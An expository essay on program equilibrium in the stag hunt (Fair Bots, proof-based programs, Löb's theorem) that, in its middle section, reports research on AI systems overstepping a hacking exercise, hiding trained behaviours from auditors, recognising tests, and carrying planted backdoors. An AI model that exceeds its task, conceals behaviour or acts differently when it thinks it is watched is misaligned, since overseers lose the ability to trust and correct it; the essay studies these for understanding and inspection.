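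Any two of the four cooperate if $\epsilon$ is above 0 and at most 2/3, and $\theta$ is at most $1-\epsilon$. The limit on $\theta$ is needed because the Fair Bot cooperates with probability $\epsilon$ even with always-defect. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the Fair Bot defects against always-defect with probability 0.9. A PrudentBot with $\theta$ set to 0.95 can't find the proof it needs, so it defects, and the Fair Bot copies it with probability 0.9. In a stag hunt with the running example's payoffs, PrudentBot would get 3 and the Fair Bot would average 2.7. Two authors who both want to cooperate can therefore lose the benefit if their programs' settings are incompatible.

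Testing behaviour doesn't always lead to agreement, either. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its partner will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC, and Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a symmetry argument. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and vice versa. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so exchanging them in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the words in both programs of a match therefore reverses both actions. When DUPOC plays CUPOD, the exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a partner that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

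Neither program refers to payoffs, so the same thing happens in a stag hunt. DUPOC plays hare and gets 3, while CUPOD plays stag and gets 0. Two DUPOC programs both play stag if their limit on proof length is large enough. By the same exchange of words, two such CUPOD programs both play hare, even though each plays stag by default and is facing its own copy.

In the stag hunt, Always-stag avoids some of these failures. It reaches stag with DUPOC, CIMCIC and the Fair Bot, which can all establish that it will play stag, but not with PrudentBot or exact-copy programs. Someone who doesn't know what program the partner has written can therefore write one line that works with many code-reading programs, but risks getting 0 with the rest.

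### Paying to read

The discussion so far has ignored the time, skill or computing power that reading takes. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can simulate the other by giving up $c$ of its own payoff. The simulation reveals exactly what the partner will do, and the player then makes its best reply. The partner either doesn't learn whether the player simulated it or can't react to it.

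Let $q$ be the probability that the partner will play stag with a reader, and assume that it is equally likely to play stag with a player who hasn't read it. In the running example, the player has three options:

- Playing hare without reading pays 3.
- Playing stag without reading pays $5q$.
- Reading pays $5q + 3(1-q) - c = 3 + 2q - c$.

Reading beats blind hare when $q$ is above $c/2$ and beats blind stag when $q$ is below $1 - c/3$. If reading reduces the player's payoff by $c = 0.3$, it is the best choice for any $q$ between 0.15 and 0.9. Without the option to read, the player would need a $q$ of at least 0.6 to risk stag. A player who gives the partner a 20 per cent chance of playing stag would then hunt hare, but with the option to read, it reads and plays stag if it finds that the partner will. When $c$ is above 1.2, reading is never worthwhile.

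Reading is less useful in Aumann's game, where hare yields 8 against a stag player. Reading yields $7 + 2q - c$ and blind hare yields $7 + q$, so reading is better than blind hare only when $q$ is above $c$. If reading lowers the payoff by 0.3, it is the best choice when $q$ is between 0.3 and about 0.96. Without reading, stag is better than hare only when $q$ is above 0.875.

These figures apply when a player is unsure what the partner will do, which is not the case in equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information* as what the player would gain from knowing the partner's action before choosing, ignoring the cost of reading. They prove that an equilibrium of the original game survives, with the player never reading, exactly when the cost is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. In both mutual hare and mutual stag, the partner's action is already certain,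 so the value is zero and the equilibrium survives at any cost of zero or more.

Reading can still appear in equilibrium when it has a cost, but in the running example it doesn't help. For a cost $c$ between 0 and 1.2, there is an equilibrium in which the player reads with probability 3/5 and otherwise plays hare without reading, while the partner plays stag with probability $c/2$. Each gets 3 on average, the same as in mutual hare.

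This contrasts with the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues use as their main example. Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings, but the company gains by instructing the AI to steal them. Without simulation, the company is so likely to cheat that Alice refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without checking. The company cheats 7 per cent of the time, which is just enough to make checking worth the price. Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had refused, and the company is $25,000 better off. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation helps both players in this way whenever having the partner move first is better for both than every equilibrium of the original game. The stag hunt fails this condition because mutual stag is already an equilibrium. A partner who expects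 stag already wants to hunt stag, so nobody has to keep reading its code or weights to make it do so, but a player who expects hare has no reason to start reading.

A subsidy changes this, because a player that earns even slightly more by reading than by not reading, whatever it finds, will always read. The partner knows this and in effect moves first, so it commits to stag for 5 instead of hare for 3. Kovařík and colleagues name the stag hunt as a game in which subsidised simulation removes the worse equilibria.

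The partner could provide the subsidy. Moving from mutual hare to mutual stag is worth 2 to the partner, so if reading costs the player 0.3, any payment between 0.3 and 2 leaves both better off than mutual hare. The payment must depend on the player actually reading, because a player who can collect it without reading is back in the original game.

### The reply from evolution

Equilibrium analysis tests whether one player would change its program while the other's stays the same. Mutual hare is much less stable in evolutionary game theory, where a few members of a large population can change together. As the previous section showed, free readers who reach stag with each other earn more than hare players in a mixed population, however few they are.

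A version of this argument requires only a visible signal, not source code. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers games with several *evolutionarily stable strategies*, which a rare mutant can't displace once almost everyone uses them. He introduces a mutant that carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff, and that checks whether its opponent carries the signal too. Against an opponent without the signal, the mutant plays whatever the rest of the population plays, so it does no worse than they do. Against another mutant, it plays the better strategy. Such mutants can therefore displace any stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another. Robson calls this a "secret handshake" and illustrates it with a simple coordination game.

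In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Robson finds that such mutants can achieve a better outcome only temporarily. The stag hunt differs, as the running example shows if a second mutant carries the signal but plays hare. In the prisoner's dilemma version, this mutant would spread because it would get 6 from each trusting partner instead of 5. It would not spread in the stag hunt, where it would get 3 instead of 5, or in Aumann's game, where it would get 8 instead of 9. Robson also argues that the handshake seems to make cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which fits Skyrms's point that repetition can turn that game into a stag hunt.

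The handshake needs a signal that hare players don't already carry. If some of them carry it by chance, the mutants play stag with them and get 0. With the running example's payoffs, the mutants stop gaining once there are two such hare players for every three mutants. A reader doesn't have this problem because it checks for the behaviour itself. Howard's exact-copy program avoids it too, because its signal is its whole text, and any program with that text isn't a hare player.

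Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of programs that could read each other completely. They used prisoner's dilemma payoffs, not stag hunt payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating alone. The population could contain eight programs, including always-cooperate, always-defect, DUPOC and CUPOD. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew when it earned more than the population average (*replicator dynamics*). All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, as the theorem requires, but no population ended there. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent, usually alongside always-cooperate and a program that copies how its partner treats always-cooperate.

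The result depended somewhat on the mix of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. One troll cooperates with every program except DUPOC, so always-defect gets 3 from it and DUPOC gets 0. Adding two more programs to this mix brought the figure back to 100 per cent. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite answer to the one they assumed, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

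These numbers don't carry over directly, since a lone stag player loses 3 in the running example and a lone cooperator loses only 1 in the simulations. But part of the result can be derived without a simulation. Under replicator dynamics, the difference between two programs' growth rates equals the difference between their payoffs. A free, accurate reader never earns less than always-hare, and it earns 2 more whenever it meets another reader, provided that two readers reach stag. If readers make up a share $s$ of the population, they grow faster than always-hare by at least $2s$, so always-hare eventually dies out from any starting mix that includes readers. The troll gives always-hare no advantage here, because a hare player gets 3 whether its partner plays stag or hare. In Aumann's game it would, since always-hare would get 8 against the troll and the reader would get 7.

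Even if always-hare programs die out, the remaining programs won't necessarily play stag, because they might include ones like CUPOD, which play hare with their own copies. Always-hare programs can also be slow to die out, because readers who make up 1 per cent of a hare population have an advantage of only 0.02 per meeting.

A loss of payoff from reading matters more than slowness. In a population of readers and hare players, if reading lowers a reader's payoff by $c$ at every meeting, readers earn $3 + 2s - c$, where $s$ is their share of the population. Their share grows only if it is above $c/2$, so when $c$ is 0.3, a group of readers smaller than 15 per cent dies out. The same threshold applies to a single player deciding whether to read, with the probability that the partner will play stag in place of the share of readers. If readers take over, always-stag players can replace them,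 because they earn 5 without the loss from reading. A population of always-stag players resists small groups of hare players, but not groups that exceed 2/5 of the population.

### Players that learn by small steps

A population of programs improves by replacing whole programs, but a trained model changes by small adjustments to its weights and may have to pass through worse behaviour to reach better. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study a simplified version of this gradual change in *Parametric Open Source Games*. Each player has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and plays stag with a probability that rises with $\theta_{\text{own}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{partner}}$. The *coupling* $\gamma$ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to its partner's number. When $\gamma$ is zero, neither player responds to the other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in the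 direction that raises its own payoff.

They prove that players who start near even odds move towards cooperation when the coupling is above

$$\gamma^* = \frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S}$$

with the payoffs labelled as in the belief threshold. For the running example this is $(3+3-5-0)/(5+3-3-0) = 0.2$. At even odds, a small increase in a player's own probability of stag costs it 0.5 per unit, because hare pays 3 and stag pays 2.5. The same increase in the partner's probability is worth 2.5 per unit to it. If the partner's behaviour moves by more than a fifth as much as its own, the gain outweighs the loss. Aumann's game requires a coupling of 0.6. With the stag hunt payoffs that Todorov and colleagues chose, the threshold is zero or less, so players starting near even odds move towards stag without any coupling.

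The result covers only players who start with near-even odds of playing stag. If both players in the running example start with the same probability $p$ of playing stag, the same calculation shows that they move towards stag when $p$ is above $0.6/(1+\gamma)$. A coupling of $\gamma = 1$ lowers this threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. No finite coupling lowers it to zero, so two players who start with a low enough probability of playing stag will learn to play hare, even though each one's number affects what the other does.

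Todorov and colleagues also replaced the simple formula with a small neural network so that players could learn the coupling. Across several standard games, players who started with a strong coupling reached high payoffs. Those who started with none did not reliably discover it, although their networks could represent it.

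## The view that learned models cannot be read as programs can

Both views so far assume that a player can work out what its partner's program will do by reading it. That is reasonable for short programs such as always-stag and DUPOC, but what a trained AI model does depends mostly on its weights. Sceptics doubt that even a player with all the weights would know whether the model will play stag.

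### From an if-statement to billions of weights

A program for the stag hunt might be "if the other text is the one-line stag script, play stag; otherwise play hare". To predict its action, a person finds the condition and checks whether it holds. The rule covers every possible partner, so one reading is enough to predict how the program will treat partners it has never met.

A language model has no line of code that chooses between stag and hare. It turns the text it receives into lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule. The last layer gives a score to every word that could come next, and the software picks one. A large share of the weights take part in every answer, so a reader can't look up the few that decide between stag and hare and skip the rest.

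A learned model is still a program, and a player with a big enough computer can run it on one particular input and see the output. But the player has no short statement of when the model plays stag, and can't try every input, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows $10^{250}$ different messages of 50 words. Searching for proofs doesn't help much either. Even if DUPOC could search proofs of up to a billion characters, a proof that works through the arithmetic of a model with 70 billion weights would be too long, because writing down the weights alone would exceed the limit, so DUPOC would play hare.

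### What lies outside the weights

The action of a model depends on more than its weights. It can be written as

$$a = f(\theta, x, r)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is all the text the model has in front of it when it chooses, and $r$ is the random numbers that the software uses to pick words. A player who holds only $\theta$ is missing the other two, and even $\theta$ may change before the game. Several things can alter the action after the player has inspected the weights:

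- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the owner puts before everything else. The other player usually doesn't see it.
- The conversation so far might include a warning about the other player, or an account of an earlier hunt that failed.
- Tools such as a search engine or a database can return different text from one day to the next.
- Sampling means that the software picks each word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely. The same input can produce stag on one run and hare on the next.
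- Fine-tuning is further training. If the owner does it after the inspection, the player has read a model that is no longer in use.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, defines full access for a security inspector as the weights and architecture together with all inputs, system prompts and configuration data. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of language models in a four-player stag hunt, illustrates how much the prompt can contain. The researchers gave every model a system prompt calling it a rational game-playing agent. In a further message, they set out the rules and payoffs and told the model that its sole objective was to maximise its own score. Someone who had examined only the weights wouldn't have known that the model was about to play a stag hunt.

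Suppose players A and B in the running example use the same model, and each sends the other its full weights. A compares the two sets and finds them identical. A's owner has written "aim for the best result that both players can reach" in the system prompt, while B's owner has written "never risk ending up with nothing". A reasons that a copy of itself will choose as it does, and plays stag. B follows its instructions and plays hare. A gets 0 and B gets 3, although A compared the weights correctly. Howard's exact-copy program doesn't have this problem, because the text it compares contains everything that determines the action.

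Identical prompts would still leave some risk. If the model plays stag with probability 0.8 and each copy draws its own random numbers, both copies play stag in 64 per cent of games, and one plays stag alone in 32 per cent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such variation in a real model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations, and stayed within it in the other 34.

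### Hidden behaviour that an inspector cannot feasibly find

An owner might also hide something in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a *classifier* (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loan applications. They prove that the company can return a model that behaves normally on ordinary applications but contains a *backdoor*. With a secret key, the company can slightly change any application to get whichever answer it wants.

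They prove this separately for two kinds of inspector. If the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, the result applies to any classifier. Without the key, the inspector can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist. If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the result applies only to certain simple networks that draw some of their weights at random. No efficient procedure can tell an altered network of this kind from an unaltered one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An inspector with unlimited computing time might succeed in either case.

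In a stag hunt, such a partner would play stag in every test the player could devise, but would play hare once its owner added some inconspicuous phrase to the prompt. The theorems don't quite establish this for a language model whose weights the player holds. A model that answers "stag" or "hare" is arguably a classifier, so the result for any classifier is relevant, but it assumes the inspector can only query the model. The result for inspectors who have the weights applies to much simpler networks.

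Kaneko gives a partial answer that does extend to language models. In most published attacks on them, the attacker plants the backdoor through training examples labelled so that the model learns to react to a secret condition. Kaneko proves that an inspector can reconstruct any condition planted this way. The model learned the condition from labelled examples, so an inspector who has as many examples can run the same training procedure to learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't use them to plant it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the inspector to recover, which is consistent with the proof.

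A stag hunter may not be able to use this result, because it requires examples of inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide them. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker plants in other ways, including those in the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### How often audits find a planted behaviour

Cryptographic backdoors are an extreme case, but inspectors also struggle with more ordinary hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 unusual behaviours that it had learned not to admit. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others grew steadily more peppy during a conversation. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then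 investigated each version many times and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued.

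Tools that looked inside the model gave mixed results. Some translated its internal activity into readable features or descriptions, and others altered that activity to push the model towards honesty or confession. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the milder training against confessing. They lowered it by three or four percentage points on versions with the stronger training. The hardest versions to audit had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. On these, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

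The versions with one of the 14 behaviours gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. This is similar to what a stag hunter fears, since a partner might play stag with everyone except one kind of player. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped the investigator find this behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation worked far better, because the model invented users who claimed to be from Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with the milder training against confessing.

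A better investigator might do better overall, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. But Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviour instilled by narrow training, as in their models, leaves clearer traces than behaviour that develops across a model's whole training. If so, a partner whose caution developed that way could be harder to read than these models.

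### Models that recognise tests

A player can also test the partner's model in a practice stag hunt. The result is informative only if the model would make the same choice in a real one, and models are getting better at telling the two apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two successive Claude models. When AISI asked them afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An inspector who relied on those remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

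Looking inside a model helps here. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers to tell test prompts from real ones. In all six models, the probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

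We can know that a model recognised a test without knowing how this affected its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from audits. In 43 per cent of them, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A stag hunter who has watched a model play stag in a test needs that estimate, because the model might have played hare if it had thought the game was real.

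Specialists can examine the same models and still disagree about why they behave as they do. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the hacking exercise. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

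Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses its own models for *misalignment*, a tendency to act against what the developer intends. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment limited to certain contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low. It also concedes that such cases may be harder to find than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A partner that generally cooperates but plays hare in one particular game is misaligned only in certain contexts, so Anthropic's stronger claim does not cover it.

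METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it wasn't an independent inspection of the models.

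The reviewers' reassurance that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is little use to a stag hunter, because any model can play hare. The stag hunter needs to know how the model is inclined to act, and the reviewers found the evidence on that inadequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same problem across the industry. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

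### Asking about a single choice

A defender of inspection can reply that a stag hunter only needs to know what its partner will choose in this game, with these payoffs, against this player, which doesn't require understanding the whole model. The audits give this some support. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often had relevant evidence but still failed to guess the behaviour, because there were so many possibilities to consider. Checking a guess was much easier than coming up with one, and a stag hunter knows from the start what to check.

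A player who has the weights, the full prompt and the sampling settings can run the model on the exact input that the partner will receive and see what it chooses, without having to interpret anything. Random sampling makes this only a little harder. If the model played stag with a fixed probability below the threshold of 3/5, six runs would all end in stag less than 5 per cent of the time, since $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$. So six out of six is fairly strong evidence that stag is worth playing in the running example. In Aumann's game, where the threshold is 7/8, the same standard requires 23 runs that all end in stag.

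Undetectable backdoors don't defeat this method. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, an inspector can't feasibly find the inputs on which an altered model misbehaves. But a player who already has the input can run the model on it and get the same answer the partner will give, even if that input triggers a backdoor. The method also works on models that can recognise tests, because a model has only its input to go on. If the rehearsal and the real game supply identical text, the model can't treat them differently, even if it classifies that text as a test.

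All of this requires the input to be exactly the same. If the owner can add a phrase to the prompt after the rehearsal, the player has the same problem as the bank, where a slight change to an application could reverse the answer. The input can also change without any intent to deceive, for instance because the date is different or a web search returns new results. In a long negotiation, the final choice depends on everything both sides have said, so the player would have to predict the conversation before it could rehearse the choice. Rehearsing many variations instead would give a good estimate of how the model responds to ordinary differences, but would probably miss a rare phrase chosen to escape notice. The narrower question is therefore much easier than the broad one when the partner makes one choice from a short, fixed text, but not much easier when the partner is an agent that browses,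 negotiates and uses tools before it chooses.

Another approach is to correct the answer for a single input instead of predicting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on 15 per cent of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. It doesn't matter if the program gets $x + y$ wrong, because it never has to compute that sum directly. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Correcting one answer also takes less computation than correcting a whole model.

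This doesn't carry over well to a stag hunt. A language model's choice between stag and hare isn't known to follow any such formula. The method also replaces the model's answer with a cleaned one, so it protects the player only if the partner's owner agrees to act on the cleaned answer. An owner willing to do that might as well let a short program that anyone can read make the choice.

Rehearsal is also harder when the partner is inspecting the player at the same time. The partner's input then includes the player's model, and perhaps the results of running it, so rehearsal can lead to the endless mutual simulation that Howard's copy test was designed to avoid.

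## How two programs that wait for each other can both choose stag

When two readers meet, each one's move depends on the other's. Each follows its rule if both play stag, because its partner also played stag, and each also follows its rule if both play hare. A method that only looks for outcomes consistent with both programs would therefore find two. Which one happens depends on how the programs predict each other.

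If programs A and B each predict the other by running it and then copy the result, neither finishes, because every simulated program starts another simulation before it can return an answer. Howard's copy test avoids this problem.

A time limit ends the loop but gives the wrong result. Suppose each program stops its simulation if it hasn't finished after a million steps, and then plays hare. The simulated B needs a few steps to set up its own simulation and a million more to run it, so A always stops before the simulated B finishes. The same happens to B, and both play hare. If the programs played stag after a time-out instead, they would both choose stag, but each would also play stag alone against any slow program that ends in hare.

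### Sometimes playing stag without looking

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop with a random draw. With a small probability $\epsilon$, its program, the $\epsilon$-grounded Fair Bot, plays stag without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner and copies the partner's choice.

Suppose A and B both submit this program with $\epsilon = 0.05$. A draws a random number, and 95 times in 100 it simulates B. The simulated B makes its own draw, and 95 times in 100 it simulates A. Eventually one of these runs draws the 5 per cent case and plays stag. The run that simulated it copies that move, and so does each run above, up to the real A. The real B starts a separate chain of runs with its own draws, and it also plays stag because a chain can only end in stag.

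The chain has $1/\epsilon = 20$ runs on average, counting the real program. The chance of needing more than 100 runs is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent. The two programs can have different text and different values of $\epsilon$. If one uses 0.05 and the other 0.2, every chain still ends in stag.

The price is a small loss against partners who play hare. Against always-hare, the program gets 0 with probability 0.05 and 3 otherwise, which averages 2.85. It therefore loses 0.15 compared with always-hare, and in Aumann's game it loses 0.35. This breaks the guarantee that a perfect reader offers, because a lone stag player's 0 is now possible. But the program needs very little optimism to be worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the partner has submitted a program that plays stag with this one, and suppose it has otherwise submitted always-hare. The program does at least as well as always-hare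 when

$$5q + 3(1-\epsilon)(1-q) \geq 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \geq \frac{3\epsilon}{2+3\epsilon}.$$

| $\epsilon$ | Average runs when two copies meet | Loss against always-hare | Lowest $q$ at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.60 | 23% |
| 1 (always-stag) | 1 | 3 | 60% |

The last row shows the original game's belief threshold of 3/5. At the other extreme, $\epsilon = 0$ is the plain copying program, which risks nothing against always-hare but never finishes when it plays a copy of itself.

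Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat in a repeated game. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each run above it corresponds to the next round. The program's loss also matches tit for tat's loss per round. In a repeated game with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, tit for tat loses 3 against a player who always chooses hare in the first round and nothing afterwards. The game lasts 20 rounds on average, so this is a loss of 0.15 per round.

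The choice of move in the 5 per cent case matters, even though the case is rare. If the program played hare in that case, it would never play stag alone against always-hare. But when it met its own copy, every chain would end in hare and both would get 3. If one program played stag in that case and its partner played hare, both with $\epsilon = 0.05$, each would play stag about half the time. Because their draws are separate, exactly one of them would play stag in about half of all games.

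In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with the program's designer, Filan (2026) objects that the repeated runs are wasteful when $\epsilon$ is small. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler (the software that prepares a program to run) could detect the pattern. It could then draw the length of the chain directly, or detect that the answer is stag for any length and skip the runs.

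### Proving what the partner will do

In the second solution, a program looks for a proof about what its partner will do instead of running it. DUPOC plays stag only if it finds a short enough proof that its partner will. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a version without the length limit, called FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

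Two copies of DUPOC both play stag, provided the limit on proof length is large enough. This is surprising because, to prove that its copy will play stag, DUPOC seems to need a proof that the copy finds a proof that DUPOC finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit within a fixed length. Critch and colleagues put the question, in prisoner's dilemma terms, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

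The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about their own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$". The theorem is that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

The condition doesn't always hold, even though anything with a proof ought to be true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can also prove outright.

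Let $P$ be "DUPOC plays stag against its copy". If $P$ has a short enough proof, DUPOC will find it and play stag, which makes $P$ true. This follows from the code, so the system proves $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem it also proves $P$, so the search succeeds and both copies play stag.

Critch and colleagues outline how this proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let $\Psi$ be the sentence "if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs play stag".

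1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\Psi$ has one. Combined with $\Psi$ itself, this yields a proof that both programs play stag.
2. Each program finds that proof, so both play stag.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs play stag. This is exactly what $\Psi$ states, so $\Psi$ now has a proof.
4. By steps 1 and 2 again, both programs play stag.

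The argument is circular in a harmless way, and it is short because no step writes out one search inside another.

The two programs needn't be identical. Let $A$ be "the first program plays stag" and $B$ be "the second program plays stag". If "$A$ and $B$" has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other plays stag, so both play stag and "$A$ and $B$" is true. Löb's theorem then applies to the combined statement. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even for programs written in different programming languages, and for some that search for proofs in different formal systems. Extra spaces in the code also make no difference, though they would lead two programs that play stag only with exact copies of themselves to play hare.

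FairBot is an idealisation, because no procedure can decide in general whether a proof of unlimited length exists. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) solves this problem by extending Löb's theorem to programs that stop searching for proofs at a fixed length. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough. Critch's version assumes that the system can check a proof with another proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues used a weaker bound, which they proved rather than assumed. That proof takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their computer-checked work.

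Two DUPOC programs therefore get 5 each in the running example, which fills the cell left open in the comparison of always-stag, always-hare and a reader.

It is less clear whether anyone could run DUPOC. As written, it searches for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues observe that if the first text it tried were the right proof, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a version with a smarter search, but leave this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues also use proofs to determine what the programs do, since running the searches would be impractical.

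DUPOC never plays stag against always-hare, so it avoids the loss of 0.15, but it needs a partner it can prove things about. The simulating program only needs to run its partner, which is why Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation when the partner is a large neural network. A program that uses proofs and one that uses simulation can also both choose stag when they meet. CIMCIC, for example, looks for a proof that if it plays stag, its partner will too. This is easy to prove about the $\epsilon$-grounded program, which either plays stag without running CIMCIC or runs it and copies its move. CIMCIC therefore plays stag, and so does its partner.

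### The trusting program plays hare with itself

CUPOD reverses DUPOC's default by playing stag unless it finds a proof that its partner will play hare. It is friendlier in one sense, because it never plays hare against a partner that plays stag. But two copies of CUPOD both play hare against each other if their proof-search limit is large enough.

The proof is nearly the same as before. Let $P$ be "CUPOD plays hare against its copy". If $P$ has a short enough proof, CUPOD finds it and plays hare, so $P$ is true. The system proves this implication, $\Box P \to P$, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $P$, and both copies find the proof. Each plays hare and gets 3, and its only reason for doing so is the proof that the other will play hare.

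So better reading can make CUPOD's results worse. With a limit of ten characters, two copies can't prove anything useful about each other, so they play stag by default and get 5 each. Once the limit is large enough, they get 3. Two copies of DUPOC go from 3 to 5 instead. Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations, whose rules can resemble programs. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. Before opening their internal workings to each other, they should adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know that you will".

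When DUPOC meets CUPOD, only CUPOD plays stag. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for any limit on proof length that both programs share, and checked the proof in Lean. Critch and colleagues had expected this result and had considered the same argument, which swaps the words for the two actions. They didn't rely on it because swapping the words in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by building a proof system whose axioms treat the two actions alike, and the result holds for that system.

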